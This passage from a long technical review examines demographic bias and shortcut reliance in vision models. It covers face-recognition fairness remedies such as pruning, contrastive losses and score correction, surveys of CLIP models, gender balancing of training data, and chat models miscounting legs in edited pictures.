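The disparity of 0.03 is close to perfect equality, but reaching it required a data intervention, and the error rose by more than half. The same flipping made the other two networks much worse on both measures. One possible reason is that flipping damages recognition of the better-served sex. Enough damage would make the two averages equal, and more would reopen the gap in the other direction. The table gives only the size of each gap, not its direction, so it can't confirm this. Either way, the method is hard to recommend because it helps one network but harms two very similar ones.

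Without flipping, the new networks look much better than the baseline. But the baseline may be weak, because Dooley and colleagues elsewhere report a 4.35% error for ArcFace on CelebA.

Their best evidence that the benefit is general is that the networks also did well on attributes that played no part in the search. They tested the networks, without retraining, on a collection labelled by race. On all five fairness measures, no existing network they compared was both more accurate and fairer. On a collection labelled by age, the network from the VGGFace2 search was right 80.0% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the best DPN. Its gap between the best and worst of four age groups was 18.8 points, compared with 22.5 for the DPN.

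Much of this may reflect a better network. One of the networks from the CelebA search was 12 points more accurate on the age test than the best DPN trained on CelebA, but its gap between age groups was 26.5 points, almost as large as the 27.2 of the fairest of those DPNs. Another program could guess a person's sex from the new VGGFace2 network's last layer 70% of the time, compared with 86–91% for DPNs. That fits the earlier chest X-ray finding, also only a correlation, that networks encoding less about patients' attributes tended to be fairer at other hospitals.

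### Gaps before any training

Dooley and colleagues also cite an experiment on untrained networks. They argue that if these networks already favour men, the bias must be "baked in" to the architecture.

*A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* (Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues, 2022) tested two networks with random weights, drawn ten times for each network, on matching photographs from CelebA. Both networks did better on men when the test set had equal numbers of men and women. They also did better on men when men made up 80% of the photographs than on women when women made up 80%.

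A network with random weights can match some photographs, because similar pictures tend to produce similar outputs. Since these networks were never trained, the result shows that training data cannot be the only source of the gap.

Both untrained networks did better on men, but this does not show that the architecture is the source of the gap, because the photographs could also produce it. Two photographs of the same woman may differ more than two of the same man, for example in hairstyle or make-up, and then almost any method of comparing pictures would do worse on women. In the mugshots that Albiero's team studied, hair and the visible area of the face explained much of the gap in missed matches. An architecture that did better on women with the same pictures would be much better evidence for Dooley and colleagues' view. Training also changes what a network responds to, so the experiment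 provides little evidence about the size of the gap after training.

Cherepanova and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion than the later paper. They write that bias must have sources beyond the imbalances they studied, and that these other sources need further work.

Their experiments with trained networks also give some support to the data view. They trained three architectures on the same mixtures of men and women, and the gap in accuracy closed for all three when about 90% of the people in the training set were women. The smallest architecture, MobileFaceNet, had the smallest gap in percentage points because it made fewer errors on both men and women, but the ratio of women's errors to men's was similar in all three.

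### What pruning costs, and to whom

Pruning changes a network without changing its training pictures, so Hooker used it as evidence that design choices affect groups differently. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA and removed between 30% and 99% of the weights during training. Removing 95% reduced overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the extra errors were spread very unevenly across groups.

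| Group | Error, all weights (%) | Error, 95% of weights removed (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 19.1 | 26.8 | 7.7 |
| Blond men | 62.7 | 67.9 | 5.3 |
| Other women | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Other men | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Blond people make up about 15% of the training pictures and suffered most of the damage.

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the relative increases in false positives (people wrongly labelled blond), which were 50% among men, only 6% among women, and 100% among older men. They connect this to the scarcity of blond men, who appear in 0.85% of the training pictures. The absolute figures complicate that explanation, because the false-positive rate among men rose by less than half a percentage point. Pruning clearly hurt the rarer label, blond, the most, but blond women lost more accuracy than blond men, who are much rarer. Blond men perhaps had less accuracy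 to lose, since the unpruned network already missed nearly two-thirds of them.

More careful pruning avoids much of the problem. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) removed the smallest weights across the whole network, rather than the same share from every layer, and trained for longer. Their networks learned all 40 of CelebA's attributes at once. With 95% of the weights removed, average accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 90.4% before.

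One study measured how much a network exaggerates the link between an attribute and a group as its weights are removed. If women make up 60% of the people with wavy hair but 65% of the people the network labels as having wavy hair, the exaggeration is 0.05. It rose only slightly until the researchers had removed 90–95% of the weights, and clearly after that.

The training task had a larger effect than moderate pruning. Even before pruning, networks trained on a single attribute exaggerated its link with sex more than networks trained on all 40 attributes together. For "oval face", the link was 0.15 too strong with single-attribute training and 0.04 too strong with joint training. Iofinova and colleagues suggest that the additional tasks encourage more robust features.

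Much of the remaining exaggeration came from the rule for turning scores into answers. Pruned networks predicted the less common value of an attribute too rarely. The researchers chose a new threshold for each attribute, the same for every group of people, so that the network predicted the attribute about as often as it occurred. This almost eliminated the exaggeration in networks with up to 90% of their weights removed, and it didn't require knowing anyone's sex or age.

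### A loss that separates lookalikes

Balancing the training set can bring the groups' average scores together without fixing false matches, which come from the few pairs of strangers who look alike enough to score high. Suppose strangers' scores average 0 in both groups but have a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 1.2 in group B. At a threshold of 3.72, the false match rate is 0.01% in group A and about 0.1% in group B.

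Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, therefore added a loss, called DeSCon, that acts mainly on the most similar strangers. ArcFace pulls each photograph towards a central point for that person, but the finished system never uses those points, because it compares photographs directly. The added loss compares photographs directly too. For a photograph a, another photograph p of the same person and several photographs n of strangers, it is:

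loss = −log [ e^(64 cos(a,p)) ÷ (e^(64 cos(a,p)) + Σ e^(64 cos(a,n))) ]

Here cos is the similarity between two photographs, which is at most 1. The exponential makes the loss concentrate on lookalikes, so it pushes away a stranger with a similarity of 0.5 about 600 times as strongly as one with a similarity of 0.4. The most reliable version, DeSCon-Hard, includes only the ten most similar strangers from the same ethnic group.

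The researchers measured inequality in false match rates with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all groups have the same rate and 1 if only one group has any false matches. They used the same threshold for everyone.

| Training faces | Network | Test set | ArcFace | With DeSCon-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50 layers | BFW | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Balanced | 100 layers | BFW | 0.64 | 0.34 |
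| Balanced | 50 layers | VGGFace2 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Balanced | 100 layers | VGGFace2 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Unbalanced | 50 layers | BFW | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The ArcFace column gives the inequality that remains after training on equal numbers of people from four ethnic groups. DeSCon-Hard reduced this inequality in every case, sometimes only slightly, and the networks still recognised about as many genuine pairs as before, or slightly more.

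On a third test set, RFW, the coefficient fell from 0.64 to 0.58 for the smaller network and from 0.88 to 0.64 for the larger one. These figures deserve less weight because the values reported for RFW differ by multiples of about 0.06, as they would if there were only eleven false matches across the four groups. In that case, one false match falling in a different group could account for the smaller network's improvement.

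DeSCon keeps the same pictures and architecture, but it changes more than the objective. Each training batch must include pairs from every ethnic group, so the training faces need ethnicity labels. When the training set is unbalanced, the method also gives rarer groups more weight, which is ordinary reweighting. A version with the same batches and weights, but with strangers drawn from all groups, had a coefficient of 0.76 in the last row's test, which suggests that choosing the closest lookalikes accounted for most of DeSCon's effect there.

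### Correcting the score after training

*DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues, 2026) changes how two faces are compared without changing the trained network. A recognition network represents each face as a point on a sphere with hundreds of dimensions. In some regions, the faces of different people lie close together, so a given similarity score is weaker evidence that two photographs show the same person. The researchers found that faces of women and of people who were not white tended to lie in denser regions.

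The method has three steps:

1. For each photograph, find the 128 nearest faces in a reference set of 54,000 people, with equal numbers from eight combinations of race and sex.
2. Estimate how crowded that region is from how closely those 128 faces resemble one another.
3. Combine the two estimates with the similarity between the photographs, so that in a crowded region two faces must be more alike to get the same score.

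This is similar to the adjustment that Geradts tested, which compared each photograph with 600 other faces. The next table shows false matches per thousand comparisons on RFW, with the threshold set to produce one per thousand for Caucasian faces.

| Network and training set | African, before | African, after | Asian, before | Asian, after | Indian, before | Indian, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
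| CosFace, Glint360K | 8.8 | 0.9 | 7.7 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| AdaFace, WebFace12M | 6.7 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| CosFace, balanced set | 6.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

These results are based on about 50 million pairs of strangers per group, so chance is less of a concern than it was for DeSCon. In the last row, the model was trained on a racially balanced set, but its false match rate was still six times as high for African faces as for Caucasian faces. Correcting the scores removed most of that gap without retraining the model. In the first row, the correction went too far, and Caucasian faces ended up with the highest rate.

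An earlier form of the correction used an unbalanced reference set and left the first network's rate for African faces at 8.0. Balancing the set by race and sex lowered the rate to 0.8. Balanced data can therefore help a great deal at the matching stage, even for a network trained on unbalanced data.

The strength of the correction depends on the number of neighbours, and the researchers compared different numbers on RFW itself. The first network's rate for African faces would have been 0.15 with 32 neighbours and 3.3 with 512. Another network improved less evenly on a second test set, where its rate for Asian faces fell from 5.2 to 2.4. A police force or bank would need labelled faces of its own to find the right number of neighbours.

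The correction's effect on false non-matches is also unclear. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the researchers used a different threshold for each group when they measured the share of genuine pairs accepted. Their figures therefore don't show whether one group gets more false non-matches when all groups share a threshold.

### Architecture, objective or decision rule

Architecture makes some difference, but which network looks fairer can depend on the measure. In Linghu and colleagues' experiments, the deeper ArcFace network recognised more genuine pairs than the shallower one trained on the same faces, but its false matches were more unequal across groups on all three test sets. The deeper network looked fairer on RFW under an older measure that gives each group its own threshold.

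Comparisons between very different architectures are hard to interpret because the networks often differ in pretraining as well. *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) tested systems that tell a live face from a fake one, such as a printed photograph. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet was more accurate and fairer than older methods, but another transformer, trained from scratch, had error rates that differed by a factor of 3.3 between ethnic groups. Using a transformer therefore doesn't guarantee fairness, and the first model's pretraining images may account for much of its advantage.

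*Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems* (Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues, 2025) has the same difficulty in a larger comparison. It tested 266 combinations of network, loss and test set on classifying faces as male or female. Larger networks had smaller gaps between the sexes, but they had also learned from far more data beforehand. In the small convolutional networks, which were trained from scratch, the effect of the loss depended on the architecture. Adding other losses to cross-entropy tended to help women and hurt men in networks with connections that skip layers, and tended to do the reverse in networks without them. The direction of the bias also depended on the test pictures. The small networks did worse on men in a set of Hollywood celebrities and worse on women in a set of cricketers, although both sets were balanced.

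The evidence that the training objective and the decision rule affect bias is somewhat stronger than the evidence that architecture does. Albiero's margin loss narrowed the gap between men and women more than adding women to the training set did. DenseFace removed most of the gap in false matches without altering the networks, whereas the architecture search through 729 blocks reduced rank disparity on VGGFace2 by 0.04. These studies use different measures, so their effect sizes are only roughly comparable. A successful correction also does not identify the cause of the bias, because DenseFace would reduce false matches even if a shortage of training faces had produced the crowding.

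Some researchers now change the data and the architecture together. *Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (2024) describes a search that chooses both the mix of groups in each training batch and the structure of the network.

Hooker argued that changing the model is often easier than collecting labels for sensitive attributes, but most of these remedies also need such labels. Dooley and colleagues needed each person's sex to calculate rank disparity, and their experiments took about 88,000 GPU hours. DeSCon needs ethnic labels for its training faces. DenseFace does not require the race or sex of the people it compares, but its developers used race and gender classifiers to balance the reference set, and classifier errors could leave that set unbalanced. Iofinova and colleagues' thresholds are the exception because they require only correct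 labels for the attribute the network predicts.

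## Surveys of many trained models

Most teams download a pretrained vision model instead of training their own, so they need to know which kinds of model rely least on shortcuts. Most university groups can't afford to train the largest models repeatedly, changing one thing each time, but they can test many published models and look for patterns in the scores.

A correlation across published models is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Suppose one laboratory publishes three models that combine a new architecture with filtered pictures, and all three score about 80%. Another laboratory's three models combine an older architecture with unfiltered pictures and score about 60%. Filtering and architecture both correlate perfectly with the score, and more such models from the same two laboratories wouldn't separate their effects. Researchers therefore also compare models that differ in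 only one recorded factor. Unrecorded differences can remain, and most published models come from a single training run, so nobody knows how much another random seed would change the score.

### A survey of 194 models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tests 194 vision-language models from OpenCLIP, a public repository. The models come from 16 families and have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. Their training data comprises 24 datasets, each with between 13 million and 12.8 billion captioned images.

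These models classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions, such as "a photo of a sedan car", and choosing the closest match. The researchers did no further training, so any shortcut a model used came from its original training. They measured accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where gender is a misleading cue for hair colour, and on UrbanCars, where the background and a nearby object can both mislead.

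The table gives rank correlations across the models. A value of 1 means the models have the same order on both measures, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pictures | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on ImageNet is also a poor predictor of performance on UrbanCars, with a correlation of 0.27. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

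Sarridis and colleagues conclude that training data predict robustness more reliably than model size. There is a difference, but it is smaller than the table suggests. When they repeated the test with 80 phrasings of the descriptions, the correlation between number of weights and UrbanCars score rose to 0.19, compared with 0.49 for number of pictures. Larger models also did slightly better on the UrbanCars pictures where both cues mislead (a correlation of 0.16), though their advantage was much clearer where both cues help (0.52).

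Very small collections may account for part of the correlation with data size. The survey includes models trained on CommonPool, an unfiltered collection, at four sizes:

| Pictures in CommonPool | ImageNet accuracy (%) | UrbanCars, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 3.8 | 21.2 |
| 128 million | 23.8 | 40.7 |
| 1 billion | 54.0 | 62.0 |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7 | 60.8 |

Models trained on 13 million pictures recognise hardly anything, so their failure on UrbanCars is weak evidence that they rely on shortcuts. As the training set grew from one billion to 12.8 billion pictures, accuracy on ImageNet kept rising but worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars did not.

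Worst-group accuracy can also be low because a model favors one answer, whatever the background. A model that ignores the background but answers "country car" too readily might get 95% of country cars and 50% of urban cars right. Its worst-group accuracy would be 50% even though it uses no shortcut. Such a preference could explain some of the large differences between models.

### Larger models trained on the same pictures

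Sarridis and colleagues found 11 groups of models in which the models differ only in network size. Larger networks were more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars, their worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, but it was higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13.

The 26 comparisons include every pair within a group, so one unusual model can count several times. The larger model lost an average of 14.9 points in the nine comparisons involving models trained on WebLI, Google's collection of ten billion captioned pictures, but gained an average of 1.5 points in the other 17. The overall average loss therefore comes from the WebLI models, which all belong to two closely related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2. The comparisons are good evidence that making a network larger doesn't reliably reduce its reliance on shortcuts, but they don't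 show that size itself makes a network more biased.

### Curated pictures or a better family of models

In the survey, models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated collection, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, a collection of similar size, averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues call CommonCrawl-2.5B unfiltered and describe the gap as "attributable to curation alone".

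That conclusion is too strong, because the DFNDR-2B models seem to come almost entirely from one family, MobileCLIP2. The six MobileCLIP2 models averaged 80.1% on UrbanCars, and their averages on ImageNet and CelebA are also nearly identical to those of the DFNDR-2B models. The family's architecture and training method could therefore explain part of the gap.

DFNDR-2B was filtered and also "reinforced", meaning its makers stored extra information from other models for the new network to learn from. DFN-2B, which was filtered similarly but not reinforced, averaged only 62.8%. The label "unfiltered" is also doubtful, since OpenCLIP's models trained on 2.5 billion Common Crawl pictures appear to come from the MetaCLIP project, which selected its pictures.

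Filtered and unfiltered data compare differently in another pair of collections, DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B. Both come from the same benchmark for comparing ways of selecting data, but only DataComp-1B is filtered. Models trained on DataComp-1B averaged far higher on ImageNet (77.3% against 54.0%) and CelebA (81.1% against 52.7%), but both groups of models averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. The two groups include different networks, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering either.

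Sarridis and colleagues also found seven matched groups of models in which only the training dataset varies. They chart the results and conclude that larger and curated datasets tend to give more robust models, but they don't state an average effect. Their separate patch-size figures allow a partial check, because they include the same basic transformer trained on several datasets.

A transformer cuts each picture into square patches before processing it. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches that are 16 pixels wide or 49 that are 32 pixels wide, so smaller patches preserve more detail about where things are. The table gives worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

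| Training collection | 16-pixel patches (%) | 32-pixel patches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pictures | 51.2 | 29.6 |
| LAION, 400 million | 66.4 | 52.0 |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million | 71.2 | 54.4 |
| LAION, 2 billion | 67.2 | 66.0 |
| CommonCrawl, 2.5 billion | 70.8 | 69.2 |

The three collections of 400 million pictures gave results 20 to 25 points apart, so the choice of pictures seems to matter a great deal even when their number and the network's design stay the same. But curation doesn't predict which collection does best, since models trained on LAION's loosely filtered pictures did better than those trained on OpenAI's curated ones.

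Patch size, an architectural choice, also mattered. Across seven matched pairs, increasing the patches from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points on average but raised it by 1.6 points on CelebA. In the table, the drop on UrbanCars was 14 to 22 points for models trained on 400 million pictures but less than two points for those trained on two billion or more. More training data may therefore compensate for larger patches, though five pairs are too few to establish this. One pair that isn't in the table, trained on DataComp, improved by 9.2 points with larger patches. Unlike the other six pairs, it also improved on ImageNet, so its two models probably differed in some other way.

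### Why CLIP coped better with new pictures

Controlled experiments on CLIP support the data explanation more directly. CLIP lost less accuracy than earlier models when the test pictures changed. For example, on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, CLIP models lost about 6 percentage points, while most models trained on ImageNet lost about 12.

CLIP differed from those models in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes:

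- the number of training pictures
- the kind of pictures
- the use of captions in training
- the written descriptions used in testing
- the contrastive loss, which trains the network to match each picture with its own caption rather than with others

More accurate models usually do better on changed pictures as well, so the researchers allowed for this:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy expected of an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet score

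If ImageNet-trained models that score 70% on ImageNet typically score 58% on the new test, a model that scores 70% on ImageNet and 64% on the new test has an effective robustness of six points.

To test the effect of training with captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained some networks to match the pictures with this text and others to predict the usual category labels. Both groups used the same pictures and vision network, and they had the same effective robustness, far below CLIP's.

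They then used YFCC, a collection of 15 million Flickr pictures on which CLIP-style training does produce robust models. They trained a network on the pictures alone with SimCLR, which needs no labels, and then taught it categories using the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet category. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on changed pictures. A CLIP-style model trained on the whole collection did only slightly better, with 37.9% and 19.9%. Captions therefore helped mainly by making it easy to assemble a varied collection without labelling it.

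The evidence didn't support the other explanations either. Several contrastive losses gave little or no effective robustness when the training pictures came from ImageNet, and changing the written descriptions didn't increase it. Earlier work had found that training on a random subset of the pictures lowers accuracy but not effective robustness. This is compatible with the survey's correlation between data size and worst-group accuracy, because worst-group accuracy, unlike effective robustness, isn't adjusted for overall accuracy.

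This strongly supports LeCun's emphasis on data, but the experiments compared only a few collections, did not vary diversity by itself, and used models far less accurate than the original CLIP. Fang and colleagues relied on OpenAI's earlier finding that architecture did not affect CLIP's robustness. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) described the cause of that robustness as an open question.

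### Balancing a billion captioned pictures

A model can still learn stereotypes from a varied collection of images. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models to test whether balancing the data by gender removes these stereotypes. Each model learned from a billion picture–caption pairs drawn from WebLI. To balance the data, a program discarded about 10% of the pairs so that men and women appeared equally often and gender no longer correlated with occupation.

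The researchers measured two kinds of bias and found that balancing the data reduced both. Representation bias is a general preference for one gender, such as rating "man" as a better description than "woman" for ordinary ImageNet pictures. Association bias links a gender with particular occupations.

Some models also trained on data in which gender no longer correlated with objects such as computers and briefcases. Without this step, a model might still link pilots with men because cockpits resemble machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. The extra balancing reduced representation bias but made association bias worse than simple balancing did, probably because the program couldn't satisfy so many requirements at once.

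The order of training also affected representation bias, which depended mostly on the last data the model saw, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Association bias depended on how much of the training used balanced data, whether that came first or last. Briefly retraining a finished model on balanced pictures may therefore correct its general preference for one gender but leave most of its occupational stereotypes in place.

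In a larger experiment, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained two SigLIP models on ten billion examples each, one with balancing and one without. They showed each model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The table gives the difference between how often each model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation with the largest difference.

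| Test pictures | Without balancing (points) | With balancing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

On FairFace, a difference of 38.8 points means choosing one gender about 69% of the time. Equal treatment would be 50%. Balancing the data lowered the figure to 65%, so most of the bias remained. Both models had the same architecture and objective, so this is better evidence about balancing than a comparison of published models.

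Balancing improved classification in the smaller CLIP models but made them worse at finding the right caption for a picture. The program had removed many pictures of people, who are rare in ImageNet but common in caption tests. The balanced SigLIP model, trained on pictures that matched their captions well, did slightly better on both tasks. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is not enough, and recommend combining it with changes to training or to the model's output.

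### Animals with an extra leg

Current chat models combine a vision encoder with a large language model, so they can answer a question about a picture partly from general knowledge. A model that recognises a chicken can answer "two" when asked how many legs it has, without counting them. This shortcut almost always gives the right answer on ordinary photographs, so exposing it requires a picture of a chicken that doesn't have two legs.

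In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to an animal or a stripe to the Adidas logo. Five leading models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly answered every question about a sample of unedited pictures. On the edited pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05% across seven kinds of task, and only 2.12% for counting animals' legs. About three-quarters of their answers would have been correct for the unedited pictures. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

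The encoders apparently captured the extra leg. A simple classifier trained on their output counted legs with 95.26% accuracy, although traces of the editing may have helped it. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that a network could recognise birds well and still give the background too much weight. Removing the background raised the chat models' average to 38.1%, which suggests that the familiar setting had made them more likely to give the usual number of legs.

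Newer models do much better. The Chinese technology company ByteDance published scores on this test on its *Seed2.0* results page in early 2026 and updated them in late April.

| Developer | Earlier model | Score (%) | Later model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | GPT-5.4 | 42.8 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5 |
| ByteDance | Seed1.8 | 62.0 | Seed2.0 Lite | 80.6 |

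Later models may differ from their predecessors in data, architecture and training method, so these gains show that developers can reduce the problem, but not which of these changes were responsible.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested counting on 554 pairs of ordinary and edited pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the edited ones. The models gave the usual number in 77% of their mistakes on edited pictures, so poor counting was not the main problem.

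The models took those tests with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Turning it on for four of them raised their average score on edited pictures by only 3.8 points, and warning the 16 models that some pictures were altered raised their average by 4.3. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones in the same family, although Vo and colleagues had found signs of the opposite in two older families. Alzahrani and colleagues also reduced the bias by amplifying the models' attention to the parts to be counted, which changes how the models process a picture but not their training data.

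Even showing a model the unedited picture for comparison may not be enough for it to count correctly. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered only 26.7% of the counting questions correctly when it saw the original and edited pictures together, 11.6 points more than with the edited picture alone.

*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small Qwen models to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Their scores on Vo and colleagues' edited animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%. On the other edited objects, such as logos and flags, the gains were smaller and less consistent, so the models had not learned a general habit of counting what was in the picture.
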